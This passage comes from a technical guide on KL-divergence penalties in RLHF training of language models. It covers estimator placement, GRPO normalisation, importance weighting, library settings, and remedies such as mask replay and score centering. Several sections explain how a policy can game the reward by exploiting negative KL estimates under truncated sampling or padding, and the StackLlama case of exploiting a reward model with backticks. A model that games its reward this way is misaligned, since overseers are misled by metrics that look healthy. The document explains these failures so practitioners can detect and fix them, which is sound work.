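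The same weakness appears in single tokens. In the earlier example, the policy raised the probability of a word in the wrong language from 0.001 to 0.5. With k1 in reward, the coefficient on ∇log π when the policy draws that word is log 500, or 6.2. With k3 in loss, it is 0.998, and it could not exceed 1 even if the reference gave the word a probability of one in a billion. Liu and colleagues describe this as a restoring force that saturates, and expect it to matter late in training, when the policy has become confident.

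They compared k2 and k3 in the loss on the same small mathematics model at β = 0.5. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference, its entropy was slightly higher, and its rewards and response lengths varied less. These results fit the theory, but the evidence is limited because they come from one small model at one unusually high β.

### Choices that lead to trouble later

A token can look harmless and still start a passage that diverges badly. The gradient for a whole response accounts for this by weighting each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens:

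∇KL = E[Σ_t (Σ_{s ≥ t} k1_s) ∇log π(y_t)]

Suppose three consecutive tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 2 and 3. The correct coefficients are 5.1, 5 and 3, so most of the first token's coefficient comes from the later tokens. A loss computed separately for each token, whether with k2 or k3, omits that contribution. With k2 the coefficients would be 0.1, 2 and 3, so the penalty would barely reduce the probability of the first token, even though it leads to the large log-ratios that follow.

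Liu and colleagues proved that k2 in loss is equivalent to k1 in reward by treating the whole response as one action. For a response of several tokens, the equivalence therefore holds if the code sums the log-ratios and then squares the total, but not if it squares each token's log-ratio and then sums the results, as a per-token loss does. Putting k1 in the reward avoids this problem as long as the training algorithm credits each token with the penalties that come after it, as PPO does with other rewards.

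Tang and Munos tested the difference where divergence was large, by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one with the KL as the only objective. Per-token k3 in the loss reduced the KL very little. The correct per-token gradient reduced it more, and versions that counted later tokens reduced it faster still, especially after subtracting a baseline to reduce noise. The benefit is probably smaller in RLHF, where the policy usually stays closer to its reference than the smaller model was to the larger one in this test.

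### The placements in full training runs

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, but not k2, in the reward and in the loss. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They always sampled five responses per question from the current policy at temperature 1.

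| Placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Stable at β = 0.05, unstable at 1 | Unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

Shah and colleagues give conflicting accounts of Qwen with k1 in loss at β = 0.1. Llama with k1 in loss was unstable at β = 0.05 but stable at 0.1, an inconsistency one would expect if the term only adds noise. Liu and colleagues found no harm from the same placement, so the noise doesn't always matter. Shah and colleagues suggest that k3 in reward collapsed because its gradient has high bias and variance. The sign error in the two-token example is a more specific possible explanation, since a penalty that pushes a confident policy further from its reference would get worse as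 training went on.

They then compared the two stable placements on two mathematics tests and on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, with 32 responses per question and three random seeds. k1 in reward was more accurate on every test. The table gives its average relative gain over k3 in loss at β = 0.05. (A relative gain of 6% would turn an accuracy of 50% into 53%.)

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
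|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Both models improved, but one gained most on familiar subjects and the other on unfamiliar ones, so the 19% isn't evidence that a correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar subjects. The same β also restrains the policy by different amounts in the reward and in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose, so the placement that restrained the policy less could have scored better for that reason alone. Comparing runs at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did, would be fairer. Shah and colleagues also measured the policies' entropy and forward KL but could not explain the gap from them.

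A further experiment makes bias a more convincing explanation. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even k3 gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k1 in both, k3 in both, and k1 in the reward only. All three outperformed k3 in the loss only. k1 in the reward only did best on mathematics, and k3 in both did best on the science questions.

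A run may not need a KL penalty to be accurate. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what short programs would do worked best with no penalty, while putting k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to hurt.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the policy, so the rollouts come from a version several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with rollouts at lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but became unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a lag of 10, where k1 in the reward again gave more accurate models than k3 in the loss.

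These results all concern accuracy. None of the experiments counted loops, gibberish or language switches, and a model can solve problems in text that is unpleasant to read. The results are good evidence about which placements train reliably, but the case that k1 in the reward also protects fluency better rests on the theory above.

A correct gradient can't make up for an unsuitable β either. *ARMOR* (2026) repeated a set of continued-training runs with k2 in place of k3. As with k3, the runs eventually collapsed at β up to 0.1, and at β = 1 they were stable but stopped improving.

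### A trap when combining k1 in reward with GRPO

GRPO's normalisation rescales the KL penalty when it is in the reward, but not when it is in the loss. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct. With the penalty in the loss, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty acts, and β sets its strength. With k1 in the reward, the penalised rewards differ slightly because the responses have different log-ratios. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 2 nats and β is 0.05, the penalised rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

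Dividing by that standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of around ±1, as large as those between right and wrong answers. β cancels out, so a β of 0.005 would give the same advantages. On every question the policy reliably answers correctly, the KL term would therefore have a strong, unintended effect on the updates, and lowering β would barely weaken it.

Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this. Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which both work that way, so their support for k1 in the reward may not extend to standard GRPO. Someone who wants to keep the division can normalise the task reward first and subtract the penalty afterwards.

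### Rollouts from an older policy

The comparison so far assumes that the current policy generated the rollouts. If an older policy, π_old, generated them, the penalty must be multiplied by the importance ratio w = π(x)/π_old(x). A penalty in the reward gets this correction automatically in PPO, which multiplies the whole advantage by the ratio. Zhang identified GRPO's unweighted KL term as an error and derived a corrected version, w × k3.

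DeepSeek made the same change in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of its later models. The correction fixes more than the age of the samples. Because w depends on the current policy, differentiating the product gives two terms:

∇(w k3) = w k3 ∇log π + w (1 − r) ∇log π = −w log r ∇log π

The terms in r cancel, leaving w × k1, the correct per-token gradient for reverse KL. Differentiating w adds the missing score-function term, so the correction matters even when π_old = π and w = 1.

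If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.1, r is 1,000. A negative coefficient makes the token more likely.

| Method | Coefficient on ∇log π if π_old = 0.0001 | If π_old = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| k3 in loss | −999 | −999 |
| w × k3 in loss | −6.9 | −0.69 |
| w × k3 with w held constant | −999 | −100 |

At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, a coefficient of −999 contributes about 40 to the update, while a correct answer in the earlier GRPO example had an advantage of 1.73. The policy rarely draws such a token, but when it does, that token can outweigh the reward signal from many others. If the older policy drew it ten times as often, as in the last column, these large updates also occur ten times as often.

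DeepSeek argues that these updates are noisy, that the noise accumulates and degrades later samples, and that training becomes unstable. The token need not be bad, since the reference gives it a probability of 10%. Bad text more likely arises because such a large update changes weights the policy also uses in other contexts. DeepSeek's account is plausible, but DeepSeek supported it with the gradient argument and general experience and did not compare runs with and without the correction.

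In the table's last row, w is held constant, which is an easy mistake to make because importance ratios often serve as fixed weights. The score-function part then disappears again, and the loss goes back to following a reweighted forward KL.

Some code limits log r to prevent overflow, but this only partly solves the problem. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains web agents on a stronger model's demonstrations, keeps log r between −20 and 8. The token above has a log r of 6.9, inside that range, so its coefficient would still be −999. With an upper limit of 5, the clamped value would no longer depend on the policy, so the coefficient would be zero. The penalty therefore stops correcting any token above the upper limit, and these are the tokens whose probabilities have fallen furthest below the reference.

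DeepSeek calls the corrected estimate unbiased, which is true at each position given the preceding text. But the estimate leaves out each token's effect on later divergence, and it doesn't correct for the fact that the preceding text was sampled from the older policy. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four placements they tested has an unbiased gradient for whole responses when the samples come from an older policy.

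Squaring the log-ratio of the whole response avoids the need for the weights. Under the best policy π*, r(y) − β k1(y), where r(y) is the reward, is the same for every response, because π* is the reference reweighted by exp(r(y)/β). If that constant is subtracted as a baseline, no response contributes to the update under π*, whichever policy wrote it. Old samples therefore don't move the optimum, and Tang and Munos note that the squared log-ratio is the only regulariser with this property. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds on the same idea for asynchronous training, using the sampler as the reference. This removes the need for a separate reference model, but the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model's language.

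### Settings in common libraries

Code that follows the published GRPO recipe puts k3 in the loss without the importance ratio. In 2025, Tang and Munos named Hugging Face's TRL and the Allen Institute's Open Instruct among the projects that might be affected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, says nearly every GRPO implementation still has the problem and advises putting the KL in the reward until libraries adopt importance-weighted k3. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a recipe for training software-engineering agents, already puts k1 in the reward and computes k3 only as a diagnostic.

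Shah and colleagues list the options that select k1 in reward in three libraries.

| Library | Settings for k1 in reward |
|---|---|
| VeRL | algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True, algorithm.kl_penalty="kl" |
| OpenRLHF | kl_estimator="k1", with use_kl_loss left unset |
| SkyRL | trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True, trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1" |

A fourth library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss. Defaults change between versions, so it is safer to set the estimator and its placement explicitly. A run that silently falls back to k1 in the loss will log a normal-looking KL while applying no penalty. *What Broke & Why* also recommends recording how the code averages the loss over tokens, because TRL, VeRL and Open-R1 have different defaults and the same recipe gives different results in each.

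## How truncated sampling lets a policy earn reward from negative KL estimates

When the reward includes a k1 penalty, a policy gains reward each time it samples a token that it gives a lower probability than the reference model does. Under plain sampling, this can't raise its average reward, because the policy also samples the tokens it has made more likely, and on average the penalties on those outweigh the gains. Truncated sampling can remove the penalized tokens and leave the ones that add reward.

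Suppose training has changed the policy's probabilities after "The soup was hot" to the ones below, with the same reference model as before.

| Next token | Policy π | Reference π_ref | k1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| but | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| end-of-text | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| today | 0.17 | 0.15 | +0.13 |
| seventeen | 0.16 | 0.05 | +1.16 |

The exact KL divergence is 0.09 nats. It is positive only because the policy now gives "seventeen" three times its old probability. With top-k sampling at k = 2, the sampler draws only "and" or "but". Every draw then has a k1 of −0.18 and adds 0.18β to the reward, and the logged KL stays at −0.18 however many rollouts the code averages.

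### The mean of k1 under a truncated sampler

For a kept set S, the mean of k1 over the sampler's draws is

E_μ[k1] = Σ_S μ(x) [log π(x) − log π_ref(x)]

Every token in S has π(x) = μ(x) π(S), so log π(x) is log μ(x) + log π(S). Substituting this gives

E_μ[k1] = KL(μ‖π_ref) + log π(S)

In the soup example this is 0.51 − 0.69 = −0.18. The first term is never negative, so the mean cannot fall below the log of the kept mass. It reaches that value only if the reference puts all its probability on the kept tokens, in the same proportions as the sampler. Otherwise the lower limit is log π(S) − log π_ref(S), so the policy earns a net bonus only if it gives the kept tokens less total probability than the reference does.

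At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so the mean KL estimate is zero regardless of truncation, and a check on the first batch won't reveal the problem.

Any other mismatch between sampler and policy follows a more general formula:

E_μ[k1] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

The mean estimate is negative whenever the sampler is closer to the reference than to the policy. Temperature can make it negative without removing any tokens. Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 49,999 others. At a temperature of 0.7, the sampler draws that token 82% of the time, and KL(μ‖π), the divergence of the sampler from the policy, is 1.4 nats. The default temperature in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* is 0.7. That setting is harmless if the code also divides both models' logits by 0.7 before computing log-probabilities, because the sampler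 and the policy being scored are then the same.

### A bonus of 37 points

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and k is 50. The policy is almost flat, with 50 tokens only just ahead of the rest, so each token has a probability of about 0.00002 and the kept mass is 0.001. The reference gives those 50 tokens half of its probability, spread evenly, or 0.01 each. Every token the sampler can draw then has

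k1 = log(0.00002 / 0.01) = −6.2 nats

The formula gives the same result, since log 0.001 is −6.9 and KL(μ‖π_ref) is log 2, or 0.7, which add up to −6.2 per token. At β = 0.2, a 30-token response earns a bonus of 0.2 × 30 × 6.2, or about 37 points.

The exact KL is 0.69 nats per token, so a correct penalty would have subtracted about 4 points. On the scale of Ziegler and colleagues' normalised rewards, 37 points is far more than the policy could earn by writing better.

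The bonus can also make the run look successful. Hugging Face advises users to watch the reward-model score minus the KL term, which should keep rising if training works as intended. That number also rises under the exploit, even if the reward-model score is flat or falling.

The possible bonus depends heavily on the sampling setting. The table gives limits on the bonus for a vocabulary of 50,000, again with β = 0.2 and 30 tokens.

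| Setting | Smallest possible kept mass | Lowest mean k1 per token | Largest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 41 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0.0002 | −8.5 | 51 |
| Always the likeliest token | 0.00002 | −10.8 | 65 |
| Minimum length not yet reached | No lower limit | No lower limit | No upper limit |

Top-p is much safer because it fixes the total probability of the kept tokens. If the policy flattens its distribution, the sampler has to keep more tokens to reach 95%. Top-k fixes the number of tokens instead, so their total probability can fall. It can also fall under min-p, because a policy can give one token 0.02% and every other token slightly less than a tenth of that, which leaves only the one token in the kept set.

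A limit of 0.05 nats per token can still matter in long responses. Over 8,000 tokens it adds up to 410 nats, which at β = 0.001 is 0.4 points of reward, when a correct answer earns 1. The policy would reach the limit only if it left 5% of its probability outside the kept set at every position while the reference left almost none there. A realistic bonus would be much smaller, but it could easily exceed the KL from useful learning and make the logged KL negative.

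### Why the text can look normal during training

In the 37-point example, the sampler draws each of the 50 tokens with a probability of 2%. The reference model would do the same under the same top-k setting, because it also rates those 50 tokens equally. Neither a reader nor a reward model could tell the two models' responses apart. Without truncation, the policy would draw 999 of every 1,000 tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, almost at random.

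A real model gives its top 50 tokens different probabilities, but the policy can still lower them all by the same factor. Suppose the reference gives its top 50 tokens 90% of its probability. In the rows below, the policy keeps the reference's proportions among those tokens, so top-k sampling produces the same distribution of responses in every row.

| Policy's kept mass | Mean k1 per token | Bonus over 30 tokens at β = 0.2 | Tokens out of 30 from outside the top 50, without truncation |
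|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | −0.59 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 0.05 | −2.89 | 17 | 28 or 29 |

The rest of the probability can't be concentrated on a few sensible alternatives, because any token more likely than one of the top 50 would itself be in the top 50. If the least likely of the 50 has a probability of 0.00005, no token outside the set can have a higher one, so the remaining 95% must be spread over at least 19,000 tokens. Few of those can fit the sentence, so the untruncated output is gibberish.

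Someone who always samples from the trained model with k = 50 might never notice the damage. Switching to top-p sampling at 0.95 would reveal it immediately, because top-p keeps about 47,500 of the 50,000 tokens when the distribution is nearly flat.

### Minimum length and padding

While a minimum length applies, the kept set is every token except end-of-text, so the kept mass is 1 − π(end-of-text). The policy has to put probability on end-of-text to earn a bonus, even though the sampler can't draw that token yet.

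Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* says the opposite, that the model can give the end-of-text token a very low log-probability and all the others very high ones. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a question on the company's forum, quotes another version of the FAQ, in which the end-of-text token gets the high value and the others get the low ones. The soup example shows which version is right. In it, the reference gives end-of-text a probability of 0.20, and in both rows the policy keeps the other four tokens in the same proportions as the reference.

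| Policy's probability of end-of-text | k1 for every token the sampler can draw | Effect on reward over 20 banned positions at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | log(0.01 / 0.80) = −4.38 | +17.5 |
| Almost 0 | log(1 / 0.80) = +0.22 | −0.9 |

The version quoted on the forum is correct. If a policy gives end-of-text almost no probability, the tokens the sampler keeps hold nearly all of the probability, so the policy's mean k1 can't fall meaningfully below zero.

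The response may read normally while the minimum length is enforced, but without it, a policy like the one in the first row stops immediately 99% of the time, leaving an empty response instead of gibberish. A maximum length doesn't cause this problem, because cutting a response off doesn't change the probability of any token the sampler draws.

Generation code adds padding tokens to finished responses so that every response in a batch has the same length. The code inserts these tokens itself, so the padding token has a sampling probability of 1 at those positions, whatever probability the policy gives it. If the training code mistakenly includes these positions in the penalty, each contributes log π(padding) − log π_ref(padding). If the reference gives padding a probability of 0.001 and the policy lowers this to one in a billion, each padded position has a k1 of −13.8, and ten of them add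 about 28 to the reward at β = 0.2.

This bonus doesn't depend on what the response says, so it needn't damage the wording directly. But it can outweigh the real reward, and it favours short responses because they get more padding. Masking the padded positions removes the bonus completely. The mask should cover every position after the first end-of-text token. Most models of this kind have no separate padding token, so the FAQ recommends padding with the end-of-text token. A mask that removed every end-of-text token would therefore also remove the one that ends the response.

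The forum user asked why these settings produce negative values, and the only reply asked which settings they meant. The FAQ correctly explains that with top-k, the policy can flatten its distribution until the selected tokens are less likely than under the reference. It also warns that the KL "can become arbitrarily small", which is true for minimum length and padding. With top-k, the KL can fall only to the limit in the earlier table.

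### How training might find the bonus

A large bonus in the objective doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Updates follow a gradient, and truncation changes the part of it that was zero under plain sampling. For a fixed kept set,

E_μ[∇k1] = Σ_S μ(x) ∇log π(x) = ∇log π(S)

When k1 is in the loss, the gradient of the KL term consists entirely of this direct incentive to shrink the kept mass. Putting k1 there only adds noise under plain sampling, as Tang and Munos showed, but with truncation each update, on average, moves probability out of the kept set.

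When k1 is in the reward, the code omits this term because it treats the reward as a constant. If the baseline at each position also equals the average return there, the KL term moves probability among the kept tokens but does not, on average, change their total probability. So the exploit is less automatic in PPO than the size of the bonus suggests.

It can still happen indirectly. PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces openings that lead to positions where the policy is already flatter than the reference. Each additional token there earns more reward, which also makes the policy less likely to end the response. A poor baseline can flatten the policy further. When returns fall below the baseline, the update lowers the probability of the sampled tokens, and some of that probability moves to tokens the sampler can't draw. Because truncated sampling never draws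 those tokens, the drift can continue without the KL penalty they would eventually incur under plain sampling.

### Reports from practice

The best first-hand evidence comes from the early development of TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* presents logs from a GPT-2 model learning to write positive film reviews, and reports that PPO exploited the text-generation rules in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Plots of the trained and reference models' log-probabilities helped in investigating the problem. Leandro von Werra, who started TRL, ran into negative KL twice, traced it to features of the generation function such as padding and minimum length, and wrote a simple sampling function to replace it. His account is credible because he had to fix the code himself, but it includes no KL values or examples of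 the damaged text.

Another early user eliminated negative KL by correcting a mismatch caused by always choosing the most likely token. The KL then ranged from about 1.5 to 16 nats, but the sentences kept getting worse. Von Werra suspected overfitting. So when negative KL and bad text appear in the same run, one may not fully explain the other.

*Unstable PPO training*, a forum post about a question-answering model, reports the most extreme value, a logged KL of −5,529.82. TRL logged a warning that this might precede failed training and that incorrect generation settings were a possible cause. Truncation alone is an unlikely explanation. The model was Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. With k = 50, the mean can't fall below −8.5 nats per token, so a total this low would take about 650 tokens at the theoretical limit. In the same run, the average importance ratio was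 about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, and the logging code then failed on values that weren't numbers. That looks more like numerical breakdown or a destructive update. The user had also tried setting a minimum length, which could only have made a negative KL more likely. Lowering the learning rate delayed the failure, but nobody in the thread identified the cause.

Degenerate text in an RLHF run often has causes unrelated to sampling. *StackLlama*, an account of training a LLaMA model on Stack Exchange questions, describes sudden jumps in reward when the model's output was mostly rows of backticks, which mark code blocks. The reward model had learned that answers containing code usually rank higher. In this case the reward model's own score rose, whereas a negative KL estimate raises the total reward through the penalty term.

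No controlled reproduction of the exploit seems to have been published. A convincing one would require training two policies that differ only in whether sampling is truncated, logging both k1 and the exact KL, and then sampling from both without truncation. Ramamurthy and colleagues' penalised models still wrote fairly coherent text despite top-k sampling and a minimum length, so the exploit isn't inevitable in a short run. The incentive certainly exists, because it follows from the arithmetic. A developer's statement supports the padding and minimum-length cases, but there is little evidence that top-k alone has ruined a real run.

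### What the remedies fix

The simplest remedy is plain sampling. Hugging Face recommends turning sampling on, setting top-k to 0 and top-p to 1, and disabling the minimum length by setting it to −1. Top-k must be set explicitly because the Transformers library defaults to k = 50. The FAQ says these settings usually cause no trouble, recommends returning to them if the KL turns negative, and suggests keeping the KL between 0 and 10. The current *PPO Trainer* configuration has no field for top-k, top-p or minimum length, so users have fewer ways to cause the problem by accident.

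Plain sampling makes the kept mass 1, so k1 is unbiased again, although noise can still make the estimate from a single batch negative. The drawback is that rollouts include the occasional odd word that truncation would have removed. Penalizing short answers in the reward can encourage longer ones without changing the sampler.

Other remedies keep the truncated sampler but change the KL estimate. The table shows the effect of each on the nearly flat policy in the 37-point example, assuming the code subtracts the estimate from the reward.

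| Estimate | Value per token | Effect on reward over 30 tokens at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | −6.2 | +37 |
| k1 with negative values set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value of k1 | 6.2 | −37 |
| k3 | 493 | −2,957 |
| k1 with the sampler's probabilities in place of the policy's | 0.69 | −4 |
| Exact KL over the full vocabulary | 0.69 | −4 |

Clamping negative values to zero removes the bonus but leaves this policy with no penalty, despite its real divergence of 0.69 nats per token. It also weakens the penalty under plain sampling, as the earlier two-token example showed.

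Taking absolute values does penalize the flat policy, but it penalizes tokens the policy has made too rare as well as those it has made too common, so the update discourages both. In the two-token example under plain sampling, the average gradient becomes −0.088, which pushes the policy further from the reference.

With k3, the bonus becomes an enormous penalty. Under truncation its mean is

E_μ[k3] = KL(μ‖π_ref) + log π(S) + π_ref(S)/π(S) − 1

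As the kept mass π(S) shrinks, the ratio π_ref(S)/π(S) grows much faster than log π(S) falls, so the policy never gains reward by shrinking it. The value 493 isn't an estimate of any KL divergence, as the PyTorch manual warns for tokens sampled from the wrong distribution. Under truncated sampling, k3 in the reward still has the sign error it has under plain sampling.

Putting k3 in the loss removes the exploit. Liu and colleagues showed in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that using any KL estimate in the loss is equivalent to multiplying ∇log π by some coefficient, which for k3 is 1 − π_ref(x)/π(x). In the flat policy, this coefficient is −499 for every token the sampler can draw, so the update strongly raises the probabilities of those tokens. The coefficient reaches zero only when the policy matches the reference on them, which also restores the kept mass. k2 in the loss also raises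 these probabilities, with a coefficient of −6.2.

Limiting log-ratios to 5 would remove this protection, since log(π_ref/π) is 6.2 here. k3 also doesn't measure how the policy divides probability among the tokens outside the kept set. In this example the reference puts half of its probability on those tokens, and the policy could move that half from plausible words to absurd ones without any k3 penalty. With top-p at 0.95, at most 5% of the policy's probability is outside the kept set.

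In TRL, whether a policy can earn reward from negative KL estimates depends partly on the algorithm. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* contrasts RLOO, which doesn't backpropagate through its KL term, with GRPO, which does. A negative estimate can therefore raise the reward in RLOO, as in PPO, but not in GRPO with its usual k3 loss.

Replacing the policy's probabilities with the sampler's turns the mean into KL(μ‖π_ref), which can't be negative. But it doesn't detect the damage, because the untouched reference model, sampled with the same top-k setting, would get the same 0.69 as the flat policy. This substitution can happen by accident. The forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* concerns vLLM, a program that many teams use to generate rollouts. Starting with that version, vLLM's "processed" log-probabilities include top-k and top-p filtering as well as temperature, so an upgrade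 can change the penalty without any change to the training code.

The full-vocabulary sum still measures the KL of the untruncated policy, except after prefixes that the truncated sampler never produces. It belongs in the loss because, as a fixed number in the reward, it would be the same whichever token the sampler drew and so wouldn't favor any token over another at that position.

The estimator from Zhang and Ba that needs less computation also works here, because it draws its extra token separately from the rollout, from outside the top k. For the flat policy, the top 50 tokens contribute −0.006 nats and the extra token contributes 0.69 nats. Code that summed over only the top 50 would report a slightly negative KL for an almost completely ruined policy.

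## Training correctly on truncated samples

Truncated sampling can make training fail even when the KL estimate is correct, because the reward part of the update is also computed as if the tokens were sampled from the untruncated policy. A run with no KL penalty can therefore fail for much the same reason as a run with a faulty penalty. Sampling without truncation avoids this problem, but some developers of large reasoning models truncate on purpose and correct the training code instead.

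### The case for truncation

Plain sampling occasionally draws a token to which the policy gives a very low probability. If this happens once in 100,000 tokens, a response of 8,000 tokens has an 8% chance of containing such a token, and one of 128,000 tokens has a 72% chance. If the response is correct, GRPO makes that token more likely along with the rest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives this as the reason to truncate, because a token that the sampler never draws can't become a training target.

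Microsoft AI (2026) ran into this problem while training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, whose responses grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens over the run. As responses got longer, foreign words began to appear in the reasoning, and training became less stable. Microsoft AI added a reward for staying in English, but the signal was weak, since one foreign word lowers the reward by only 0.0025 under its settings. It found top-p sampling about as effective as this reward at preventing single, improbable foreign tokens. Truncation can't do much when the policy already assigns a foreign word high probability, because that word is then in the kept set.

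Ramamurthy and colleagues built truncation into the training algorithm in 2022. Their natural language policy optimization (NLPO) is a variant of PPO that keeps a second copy of the policy and refreshes it only after a set number of updates. The policy can sample only from the copy's top-p tokens, and NLPO rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Because the copy lags behind, a token that has just become likely under the policy may stay unavailable until the next refresh.

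### What goes wrong when the training code ignores truncation

Take the policy from the first example about hot soup and a sampler that keeps only "and" and "but". Suppose that every response gets an advantage of +1 whatever it contains, so there is nothing to learn. Each update raises the raw score, or logit, of the token that the sampler drew and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Under plain sampling these changes cancel on average. Under truncation the average change is proportional to μ − π:

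| Next token | Policy π | Sampler μ | Average change in logit, truncation ignored | Average change, mask replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.21 | 0 |
| but | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.09 | 0 |
| end-of-text | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| today | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| seventeen | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

(The changes are per unit of learning rate. The last column belongs to the remedy described below.)

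With an advantage of +1, the policy moves toward the sampler's distribution and becomes more certain. With an advantage of −1, every sign in the fourth column flips, so the update lowers the probabilities of "and" and "but" and raises that of "seventeen", which never appeared in a rollout and so was never scored. After enough of these updates, the policy puts much of its probability on words like this.

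GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it might seem that no constant advantage is left to do this. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why one remains. At any position in a response, the average update is

E_μ[A ∇log π] = E_μ[A] E_μ[∇log π] + Cov_μ(A, ∇log π)

where A is the advantage. The covariance is the useful signal, since it depends on which token led to which reward. The other term is drift, and it vanishes only if E_μ[∇log π] is zero or the average advantage at that position is zero. Group averages don't make the advantage zero at each position. After a promising opening the average advantage is positive and the policy moves toward the sampler, and after a mistake it is negative and the policy moves away. An accurate value model would remove the drift by predicting the reward from each position, so PPO is less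 exposed than GRPO, at least to the extent that its value model is any good.

The policy keeps drifting toward the sampler because the sampler is a truncated copy of the policy and is refreshed during training, whereas drift toward a fixed sampler would eventually stop. Marek and Ryabinin tested the mechanism by slightly altering the sampler's weights while training a small model on Countdown. Training was least stable when each reward was 0 or 1 and most stable when the group average was subtracted, as expected if the size of the drift depends on the average reward.

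### Mask replay

Mask replay makes the training code use the distribution that the tokens actually came from. The sampling program records the kept set S at every position. During training, the code sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before computing probabilities, which gives

log π_S(x) = log π(x) − log π(S)

In the soup example, the training code now gives "and" a probability of 0.71 and "but" 0.29, as the sampler did. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the technique Keep Sampling Mask.

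Later updates on the same batch also need the mask, because without it the importance ratio is wrong. Suppose an update raises the policy's probability for "and" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers "but" from 0.20 to 0.10. Renormalised over the kept set, these become 0.86 and 0.14, so the ratios to the sampler's probabilities are 1.20 and 0.50. If the code omits the mask but still divides by the sampler's probabilities, the ratio for "and" is 0.60/0.71, or 0.84, which wrongly indicates that the update made the token less likely. According to DeepSeek, truncation leaves the old and new policies with different sets of available tokens, which breaks the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilises training.

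*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with the mask preserves language consistency during training, but gives no figures. The same run also used a language consistency reward on reasoning tasks, so it is hard to say how much the mask contributed. Microsoft AI found that updating the logits of excluded tokens could make training diverge within a few steps, and that replaying the mask substantially reduced the divergence between the sampling and training policies.

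Recording the kept tokens requires extra storage and data transfer. Microsoft AI chose p = 0.97 as a compromise, because higher values allow more exploration but produce larger masks to transfer. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that at the same setting the kept set averages fewer than five tokens and the overhead is negligible. Five token IDs at four bytes each take 20 bytes per position, or 160 kilobytes for a response of 8,000 tokens. A bitmap with one bit for each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would take 150 megabytes for the same response. Xiaomi uses such a bitmap only to move the data off the GPU, then switches to a compact list.

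Replay trains the truncated policy, and tokens outside the kept set at a given position get no direct update there. The finished model should therefore run with the same truncation it had in training. Microsoft AI did this in its evaluations, with a temperature of 1 and p = 0.97.

If the run has a KL penalty, the code can apply the same mask to the reference model. The average log-ratio is then a true KL divergence between the two restricted distributions, at least while the rollouts come from the current policy, so it can't turn negative and act as a bonus, as it did in the previous section. The penalty still doesn't account for the probability the policy assigns to tokens outside the kept set.

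### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's remedy leaves the policy's probabilities alone and corrects the gradient. The gradient ∇log π(x) of a sampled token is known as its score. Score centering subtracts the average score under the sampler:

∇log π(x) − E_μ[∇log π]

The average of this difference under the sampler is zero by construction, so the drift disappears and only the covariance remains.

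For a truncated sampler, this is the same update as mask replay. The gradient of log π_S(x) is ∇log π(x) − ∇log π(S), and

∇log π(S) = Σ_S ∇π(v) / π(S) = Σ_S μ(v) ∇log π(v) = E_μ[∇log π]

So dividing by the kept mass subtracts exactly the average score. Replay and score centering agree when the rollouts come from the current policy. They differ somewhat on older rollouts, because replay weights the average by the current policy's probabilities within the kept set, while score centering uses the sampler's original ones.

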